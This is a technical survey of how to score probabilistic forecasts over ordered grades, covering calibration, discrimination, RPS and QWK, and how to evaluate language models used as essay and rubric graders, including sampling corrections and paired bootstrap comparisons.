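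Recalibration wasn't enough in a recent study of language models. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For the unanswerable questions, one classifier's training examples included the passage and the other's had a blank instead. The team then calibrated both classifiers on the same labelled examples. On one model and dataset, the classifier trained with the passages had a Brier score of 0.088 against 0.106, and an AUC of 0.947 against 0.923. In a CORP decomposition, most of the Brier difference came from discrimination (0.167 against 0.152), while miscalibration differed by only 0.002.

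### Good rankings, good calibration and later users

A forecaster can rank cases well and still give unusable probabilities. The near-zero forecaster's C index is as good as the truthful forecaster's, so someone who read only the C index would not know that clinics with low thresholds would miss follow-ups.

Good calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares economists' average forecast of US recessions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the forecasts of one frequent participant over 61 quarters. One quarter ahead, the participant was better calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.019 against 0.045. But the average forecast had about twice the discrimination, 0.104 against 0.053, and a better Brier score, 0.118 against 0.143.

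The definition of calibration also matters. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes three definitions for several classes. The most common one checks only the probability of the class with the highest forecast probability. A stricter one checks the probability of each class separately, and the strictest checks the whole forecast at once. The swapped forecaster passes the most common check perfectly, because the stage it rates most likely has a forecast probability of 0.5 in both groups and occurs half the time. Yet it gives stage 2 a probability of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.4. For ordered classes, it is better to check the cumulative probabilities at each cut, since decisions such as "treat from stage 2 upwards" depend on them.

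People who use a model later may also have different thresholds from those its developers had in mind, but a hard grade, or a measure of hard grades, fixes one threshold for everybody. A *Murphy diagram* plots the average loss from acting on the forecasts at every threshold from 0 to 1. For the solar flares, the Dublin forecasts led to smaller losses than the Korean ones at thresholds up to about 0.30, and larger losses above 0.50.

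### Is one strictly proper score enough?

A strictly proper score already includes both calibration and discrimination. Reporting them separately is unnecessary if the task is only to choose between forecasts that people will use exactly as issued, and if the score weighs errors by how much they matter to those people. AUC alone is not enough for making this choice. Prati and Johari point out that it need not be proper, and the statistician David Hand has argued that using it to compare classifiers amounts to weighing errors differently for each one.

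But developers can usually change a forecast before anyone uses it. The base-rate forecaster beats the swapped one on RPS, 0.210 to 0.215, so a developer who looked only at the score would discard the swapped forecaster, which uses the test. After recalibration, the swapped forecaster scores 0.170, while the base-rate one still scores 0.210. When two proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently, splitting each score into calibration and discrimination shows whether the disagreement comes from errors that recalibration could remove.

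However, having several measures could let authors pick the most flattering one. Lane counted 82 measures of calibration, with about ten new ones a year recently. The split limits this freedom because its parts must add up to the published score. If an author reported a small miscalibration from one method and a large discrimination from another, readers could see that the sum was wrong. Some freedom remains, as the two values for Frankfurt, 0.16 and 0.34, show. Authors should therefore name the main score and the recalibration method before they see the results, and report the other measures whether or not they are favourable. Publishing the forecasts and outcomes is a stronger safeguard, because readers can then compute any measure they like.

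### Clinical practice and guidance

Clinical researchers report discrimination far more often than calibration. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, examined 71 studies of yes-or-no outcomes; 64 of them reported AUC and 56 did not address calibration. For ordered outcomes, Edlinger and colleagues say researchers had proposed measures of discrimination but "barely addressed" calibration. One earlier study had checked calibration only after merging the classes into two, which loses information and can group together patients who need different treatment.

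Their simulations suggest that the omission matters. When the data violated the proportional odds assumption, models that relied on it often gave poor probabilities, with calibration slopes far from 1 even when fitted to large samples. Edlinger and colleagues generally recommend multinomial regression, which ignores the order of the classes, although it needs more data.

The TRIPOD+AI statement, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, asks authors to specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance. It gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples but leaves the choice to the authors. Van Calster and colleagues, however, consider four items essential: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. Their advice is for yes-or-no outcomes, but authors can apply it to an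 ordered scale by reporting AUC and a calibration plot at each cut.

### What to report

For a model that gives probabilities for ordered classes, the following set is small enough for one table in a paper.

| Report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| RPS or NLL, chosen in advance, next to the score of the base-rate forecast | Whether the probabilities, used as issued, are better than no information |
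| Miscalibration term of that score, with the recalibration method | How much better the score could be after recalibration |
| Discrimination term of that score | How much the forecaster's information is worth once the probabilities are right |
| Calibration plot or slope at each cut | Whether the probabilities are too extreme or too cautious, and where on the scale |
| C index (with the version named) and AUC at each cut | How often the model puts two cases in the right order, and which classes it confuses |
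| QWK, with the decision rule and the table of true against predicted grades | How well the final grades agree with the true ones |
| Number of cases in each class | How difficult and how varied the test set was |

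## Scoring language models that assign grades

Large language models now mark essays, exam answers and the output of other models. Most studies collect a single grade per item from the model and report its agreement with human grades as QWK, so they have no probabilities to score.

### Agreement with human markers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies of essay marking that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded a QWK for 38 of them. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most were above 0.30. QWK also varied widely within some studies, and in one it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an average, because some studies published only their best result while others gave a mean or the full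 range. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and sample essays, but they call this a descriptive impression and not a test. Nearly half the studies used GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed.

Comparing results on the same questions removes some of this variation. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) analysed 890 QWK values for ten short-answer questions from the Kaggle contest on schoolchildren's answers. Hardy fitted a regression to ½ ln((1 + QWK)/(1 − QWK)), which spreads out values close to 1. Agreement with human markers was lower on questions about reading passages than on science questions. It was also lower for GPT-type models, which process text from left to right, than for models with an encoder, which process a whole answer in both directions at once.

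The abstract gives the second gap as 0.37, which appears to be the regression coefficient of −0.39 converted back to the QWK scale without a baseline. But the effect on QWK depends on the starting point. From a QWK of 0.78, one of the regression's baselines, the coefficient lowers QWK by 0.20, to 0.58. Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the coefficients.

The meta-analysis also found no relationship between how well two humans agreed on a question and how well models agreed with humans, though with only ten questions the estimate is very uncertain. One question asked children to name a character trait of a girl in a story and support it with a detail. Two human markers had a QWK of 0.968, the highest of the ten questions, but the best published model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. When Hardy repeated some of the experiments, models often accepted an action or a passing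 emotion, such as "helping" or "frustrated", as a character trait.

Published values are probably too high on average. Hardy found 75 papers that tested such models on this dataset, and 65 of them either didn't use QWK or left out some of the ten questions. Some of the omitted questions were the hardest for models to grade.

### The 0.70 threshold

Li and colleagues judge their results against a QWK of 0.70 and conclude that many fall short. They credit the threshold to a 2012 report by Ramineni and colleagues on e-rater, a program that scored essays for the TOEFL English test. Doewes and colleagues credit it to Williamson and colleagues, and Williamson is also an author of the e-rater report, so both citations lead to the same group of testing researchers. Two sets of grades with a correlation of 0.70 share 49% of their variance, so about half the variation in one set is unrelated to the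 other.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, describe a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 as acceptable and 0.80 as the target for a system in regular use. They also cite a different standard from Ramineni and Williamson (2013), that a machine should agree with a human at least as well as two humans agree with each other. Their graders, built on commercial models, reached substantial agreement on Massachusetts state exams in mathematics and science, but results in English were more varied.

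A model can pass one standard and fail the other. On Hardy's character-trait question, the model with a QWK of 0.734 passes the first and badly fails the second. When humans disagree a lot, a model can fail the first and pass the second. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested automated judges on rubric items, where a judge rates one criterion at a time, such as the grammar of an essay. For six sets of items with several human raters, they compared each rater with the rounded average of the others. The average QWK for each set was between 0.29 and 0.52, so the human raters would, on average, have failed the 0.70 test on all six.

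### Noisy human grades

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate the limit that rater disagreement sets on a model. We again assume two raters whose grades are an essay's true quality plus independent noise, with a QWK of 0.75 between them. The table compares a second human rater with an ideal model that knows every essay's true quality.

| Grader | QWK against one rater | QWK against the mean of two raters |
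|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Ideal model | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A model can agree with a rater better than a second rater does, so agreement between humans is not an upper limit. A model's highest possible correlation with one rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters. That limit is 0.87 here. If two raters correlate at less than 0.49, no model can reach a correlation of 0.70 with either of them.

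The second column shows how a common mistake arises. A model exactly as noisy as a human scores 0.80 against the mean of two raters, and comparing this with the 0.75 between the raters would wrongly suggest that the model is better. The model and the raters need to be scored against the same target. Rao and Callison-Burch nearly do this by comparing each rater with the mean of the others, although they point out that this mean includes one rating fewer than the label they use for the models.

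Besides QWK, Tian and colleagues report the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE). In its simplest form, it is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the human grades. It is 0 for a grader that gives every essay the average mark and negative for a worse grader. They cite an earlier study in which models marking short answers without examples had a PRMSE of −0.62. If the variance of the rater noise is known, subtracting it from the numerator and denominator of the ratio gives the ideal model a PRMSE of 1. Half the mean squared difference between two raters' grades estimates that variance.

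Rater disagreement also limits how low the RPS can go. The expected RPS of the true probabilities is half the average distance between two random draws, divided by K − 1. If two raters grade each item independently, their grades are two such draws, so half the average distance between them, divided by K − 1, estimates the lowest expected RPS that any forecaster could reach. For patients in group A, two draws differ by 0.68 grades on average, which gives the truthful forecaster's 0.170. Calculating any of these limits requires separate grades from at least two raters. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, could not do so for 67 essays from an Italian psychology course, because nobody had recorded which rater gave which grade.

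The choice of label also determines which forecast scores best. Suppose many raters would split 50%, 40% and 10% over grades 1, 2 and 3 for similar essays. If each forecast is scored against the grade of one rater chosen at random, the forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an expected RPS of 0.170 and the forecast (1, 0, 0) has 0.300. If the label is instead the majority grade of a large panel, it is always 1, so (1, 0, 0) scores 0 and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.130. Scoring against every rater separately and averaging gives the same ranking as using one random rater, with less noise. Scoring against the majority grade rewards a model for predicting the vote, which is reasonable only if people want to know the vote.

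### Strict judges and bunched grades

Rao and Callison-Burch report each judge's *offset*, its average grade minus the average human grade, alongside QWK. They tested three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no text. On six of the seven sets of ordered items, Jev and all three language models graded lower on average than the human raters. The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Humans gave 36.3% of the essays one of the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the language models gave more than 4.2% of them those levels. Jev and the language models had an average QWK of 0.18 with the human labels and 0.38 with each other, so agreement between automated judges is weak evidence that they are right.

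The size of the offset depends on how the human grades are rounded. Almost half of the ELLIPSE labels are averages that fall exactly between two levels. The Decider's offset was −0.46 levels when the researchers rounded those averages up, −0.23 against the unrounded averages, and almost exactly 0 when they rounded them down.

The average and spread of a judge's marks limit its QWK, however well it ranks the essays. In the Italian study, each of five models marked every essay three times. The table gives the average total mark out of 30 and its standard deviation for the human raters and for each model's mean over the three runs. The last column, calculated from the moment form of QWK, is the QWK a model would reach if its marks correlated perfectly with the human ones.

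| Grader | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest possible QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 26.34 | 2.17 | |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.14 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.98 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 27.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v2 | 26.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 24B | 25.63 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

None of the five could have reached 0.70 on the total mark. Gaggioli and colleagues also found low agreement on the four separate criteria, but a low QWK alone can't show whether a model misjudged the essays or only used a narrow part of the scale.

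The second fault can be corrected after grading. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 correction methods on 62,621 grades from four models. Their preferred method replaces each model grade with the human grade at the same percentile. For example, if 30% of the model's grades are 3 or lower and 30% of the human grades are 4 or lower, a 3 becomes a 4. Fourteen of the 17 methods gave a statistically significant improvement over the raw grades. The median rank correlation with the human grades was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the correction changed how the models used the scale but not how they ranked the items.

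Subasic and colleagues also measure how closely the overall distribution of corrected grades matches the human one. A perfect match doesn't show that individual items are graded correctly, because a grader that assigned the human grades in random order would achieve it. They report the average absolute error as well, which would reveal that grader's mistakes on individual items.

A statistical model can estimate strictness directly. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the *many-facet Rasch model*, in which the log-odds of a score of k against k − 1 are the ability of the system that wrote the answer, minus the difficulty of the item, the severity of the rater and a threshold for that step. Because the model accounts for severity, a system gains no advantage from a lenient rater. *Skewed Score* (2025) estimates the difference between an automated grader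 and a human expert with an ordered logistic model, a cumulative-link model like the one fitted to the three-stage example. In its example, the automated grader was stricter than the expert.

### Getting a forecast from a language model

The most direct way to get a probability for each grade from a language model is to use its *token probabilities*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can read off the probabilities of "1" to "5" at the point where the grade appears and divide each by their sum. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes-or-no verdicts, adding up the probabilities of different tokens that express the same answer. It notes that a single sampled verdict discards most of the information in the distribution. Some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, so a grade outside the list would appear to have probability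 0.

Token probabilities are often too extreme. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities with the probabilities it stated in its replies when judging 490 pairs of answers. Token probabilities below 0.2 that the first answer would win averaged 0.03, but the first answer won 31% of the time. Stated probabilities below 0.2 averaged 0.17, and the first answer won 12% of the time. If every forecast in each group equalled the group's average, the excess NLL would be 0.49 for the token probabilities and 0.01 for the stated ones, and the excess squared error would be 0.078 and 0.003 respectively. However, stated probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 were poorly calibrated, averaging 0.69 when the first answer won only 46% of the time.

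The study's explanation is that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence after it has committed to a form of answer. Similarly, when a model reasons before it replies, the probability of the final grade depends on one chain of reasoning, and another chain might have led to a different grade.

Any model can be asked for a *stated distribution*, such as "31% for grade 1, 4% for grade 2". *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used this method for survey answers because earlier work had found that it matched human opinions better than token probabilities did. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), however, stating a whole distribution improved (lowered) the Brier score on several datasets and worsened (raised) it on others, including a set of olympiad mathematics problems. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) says that researchers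 used to recommend token probabilities, and its comparison of 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found a shift in those released since 2025.

Language models also usually state probabilities as round numbers, which matters more for NLL than for RPS. If rounding moves each cumulative probability by at most 0.05, the expected RPS of a forecast that was correct before rounding rises by at most 0.0025. But if a grade's probability is rounded from 3% to 0, the NLL is infinite whenever that grade occurs, unless the researcher clips the zeros.

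*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated ones, or the reverse, so an evaluation has to specify which kind it tested. The choice depends on the use, so if teachers will see only the model's written reply, the stated probabilities are the ones to score.

### Repeated sampling

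The remaining method is to ask the model for a grade several times and use the share of replies that give each grade as its probability. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses token probabilities where they are available and ten samples otherwise. Sampling is simple, but a small sample distorts the scores.

Suppose that a language model's true distribution for each patient is the truthful forecast, and we estimate it from five samples. For a group A patient, the chance that the stage that occurs is missing from all five samples is

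0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.4 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.106.

About 11% of cases therefore get an infinite NLL, although the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Sampling affects RPS less. Let M be the number of samples, F_k the share of samples in class k or lower, and P_k the model's own cumulative probability. F_k equals P_k on average and has a variance of P_k(1 − P_k)/M, which adds to the expected squared error at each cut. For the truthful forecaster, the expected squared error without sampling is P_k(1 − P_k), so sampling multiplies the expected RPS by 1 + 1/M. With five samples, it rises from 0.170 to 0.204.

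| Number of samples | Cases with infinite NLL | Expected RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.6% | 0.204 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 0.187 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 0.176 |
| No limit | 0% | 0.170 |

If one model is scored from its token probabilities and another from ten samples, the second would therefore have a disadvantage of 0.017 on this population, nearly three times the gap between the truthful and near-zero forecasters.

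To correct the RPS, we need an estimate of the extra variance that uses only the samples. The natural candidate is F_k(1 − F_k), and its average is

P_k − [P_k² + P_k(1 − P_k)/M] = P_k(1 − P_k) × (M − 1)/M.

The expected value of F_k(1 − F_k)/(M − 1) is P_k(1 − P_k)/M, which is the unwanted term. Subtracting F_k(1 − F_k)/(M − 1) from the squared error at each cut therefore gives a corrected score with the same expected value for any number of samples M ≥ 2.

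For example, suppose the five samples are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the patient is in stage 1. The sampled shares at the two cuts are 0.4 and 0.8, so the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean, the ordinary RPS, is 0.20. Subtracting the corrections, 0.4 × 0.6/4 = 0.06 and 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04, leaves 0.30 and 0, so the corrected RPS is 0.15.

If j of the M samples are on the wrong side of a cut, the corrected score's term for that cut is j(j − 1)/(M(M − 1)), the share of pairs of different samples in which both are on the wrong side. The exact squared error is the probability that two independent draws are both on the wrong side, so the correction just leaves out pairs of a sample with itself. The corrected score is therefore never negative.

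Without the correction, the RPS can favour a model with less accurate probabilities. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they run a simulation a limited number of times. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the uncorrected continuous RPS rewards overconfident forecasts. In the three-stage example, a model that always samples from (0.5, 0.5, 0) in group A has an expected RPS of 0.200 with five samples. The model with the true probabilities scores worse, at 0.204, even though the first model never predicts a stage that occurs in 10% of cases. After correction, the scores are 0.175 and 0.170, so the model with the true probabilities scores better.

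No exact correction of this kind exists for NLL, because the expected value of any finite score calculated from M samples is a polynomial in the class probabilities, and a logarithm isn't. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction for normally distributed forecasts, which doesn't help with grades, and shows that the uncorrected log score favours forecasts that are too spread out, the opposite of what happens with the continuous RPS. Adding one imaginary sample to every class before calculating each class's share of the samples avoids infinite scores. With five samples, the truthful forecaster's expected NLL is then 1.043, well above the exact 0.943 and not far below the base-rate forecaster's 1.089. Taking more samples or using token probabilities is better if NLL is the main score.

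The RPS correction assumes that the samples are independent draws from the distribution we want to score. In one method from the survey-answer paper, the model writes 30 answers in a single reply, as a string of digits, and these aren't independent because each digit can depend on the earlier ones. The *temperature* setting can also break the assumption, because it changes the distribution we sample from. It raises the probabilities to the power of 1 over the temperature and rescales them, so values below 1 make the replies less varied. Gaggioli and colleagues used 0.25, which is sensible for consistent marks but would turn the truthful forecast for group A into about (0.709, 0.290, 0.001). The NLL would rise from 0.943 to 1.345 and the RPS from 0.170 to 0.197, however many samples we took.

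Sampling also affects QWK. If the model gives each patient one stage drawn at random from the truthful forecast, its QWK is 0.27, compared with 0.50 if it gives the most probable stage. Averaging five draws gives 0.38. A low QWK may therefore come partly from asking a model only once.

### Studies that use the whole distribution

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* shows what the RPS can measure beyond accuracy. The researchers took 770 claims from two US government climate assessments, which label each claim's confidence as very high, high, medium or low. They asked 19 models to choose the label and used the token probabilities of the four options as the forecast. In some conditions, the user insisted on a label far from the right one, for instance by citing leading scientists.

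Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% when the user pressured it by citing experts. Under the same pressure, it reached 58.6% when the prompt described the evidence and the assessment's reasons for its confidence. Gemma-3-12B did worse with partial evidence than with none. Its accuracy fell from 26.9% to 11.7% when the prompt included the evidence and the gaps in research. Its RPS also rose, which means its probabilities moved further from the right label, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

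"High" is the right label for 53.9% of the claims, so a model that always chose it would be slightly more accurate than Mistral-7B was without pressure. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% both with and without an appeal to authority. It may have given nearly the same answer every time, in which case its robustness is of no use. The base-rate forecast, which gives the label frequencies for every claim, has an RPS of 0.371 when summed over the cuts, as in the paper, or 0.124 when averaged. A model with a higher RPS than this forecasts worse than the label frequencies, which take no account of the individual claims.

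The RPS can also be used to predict a range of grades instead of one. Haas and colleagues use it for *conformal prediction*, a method that turns any model's forecasts into sets of classes that contain the right one with a chosen frequency. They first compute the RPS of the model's forecasts on a sample of cases with known outcomes. For sets that should be right 85% of the time, the threshold is the value that 85% of these scores don't exceed, adjusted slightly for the sample size. The set for a new case contains every class whose RPS would be no higher than the threshold if that class were the outcome.

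For the truthful forecaster, the RPS is 0.13 for 90% of patients and 0.53 for the rest, so the value is 0.13. The set is stages 1 and 2 for group A and stages 2 and 3 for group B. The base-rate forecaster has an RPS of 0.09 for patients in stage 2 and 0.29 for all others, so its value is 0.29. Its set is all three stages for every patient, so it always includes the true stage but doesn't narrow down the possibilities. For any model, the method guarantees how often the sets are right if the new cases resemble the known ones, but less informative models produce wider sets. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could be wrong more often for one type of essay than for another.

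The RPS sets never have gaps. Moving the supposed outcome up from class k to class k + 1 changes the RPS by (2P_k − 1)/(K − 1), which is negative while the cumulative probability P_k is below one half and positive once it is above. The score therefore falls until the median class and then rises, so the classes with low scores are neighbours. In tests on medical images, photographs of faces and tables of data, the RPS sets were not always the smallest, but when they missed the right class they tended to miss it by less. Haas and colleagues didn't test language models, but in automated marking such sets could help to decide which essays need a human marker, for example all those whose set contains more than one grade.

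### Comparing two graders

A difference between two models on one test set may be due to the choice of items. The usual check is the *paired bootstrap*. It draws as many items as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, scores both models on them and takes the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If it excludes zero, the difference between the models probably isn't due to the choice of items. QWK isn't an average over items, so each repetition has to recalculate all of it, including the expected disagreement.

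Comparing two models takes far fewer items if both are scored on the same ones. In the three-stage example, the near-zero forecaster's RPS is worse than the truthful forecaster's by 0.006 on average, and the difference for a single patient has a standard deviation of 0.045. If the forecasters had separate patients, the standard deviation would be 0.20, because some patients are harder to predict than others, and the comparison would need about 20 times as many patients. Even with the same 200 patients, a typical 95% interval for the average difference would run from about 0 to 0.012.

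Rao and Callison-Burch resample whole submissions 10,000 times, because an essay's ratings on different criteria are related. They call two judges different if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excludes zero, and equivalent if the 90% interval lies within 5 percentage points of zero. They call any other result inconclusive. Of 27 comparisons between Jev and a language model, eight showed a difference, eight showed equivalence and 11 were inconclusive. Only four of the differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. If the study had reported only significant differences, readers could have mistaken the 11 inconclusive comparisons for equivalence.

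These intervals don't account for variation between runs of the same model. In a spot check, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 71 of 82 items. Repeating the runs and resampling them along with the items would include this variation in the intervals.

Researchers can also inflate kappa by choosing the decision rule on the test set. Suppose a model gives random scores to 100 essays, 50 of which deserve a pass. A pass mark fixed in advance gives an expected kappa of 0. If the researchers try every possible pass mark and keep the best, the expected kappa is 0.12, and with ten essays it is 0.31. A scale with more grades has more cut points to adjust, so the inflation can be larger.

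Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect on real data. They combined a cheap judge with a more expensive one, which took over whenever the cheap judge's confidence was below a threshold. With Jev as the cheap judge and the threshold chosen on the test items, the combination beat the best single judge by up to 2.0 points of accuracy. When they chose the threshold on a random half of the submissions and tested it on the other half, the largest average gain over 50 such splits was 1.5 points. On one set of items, this change turned a gain of 0.6 points into a loss of 0.9. Subasic and colleagues kept 30% of their data for testing and fitted none of their corrections on it. Anything else chosen by looking at human grades, including the cut points between grades and the correction for a strict judge, also needs to be tested on separate data.
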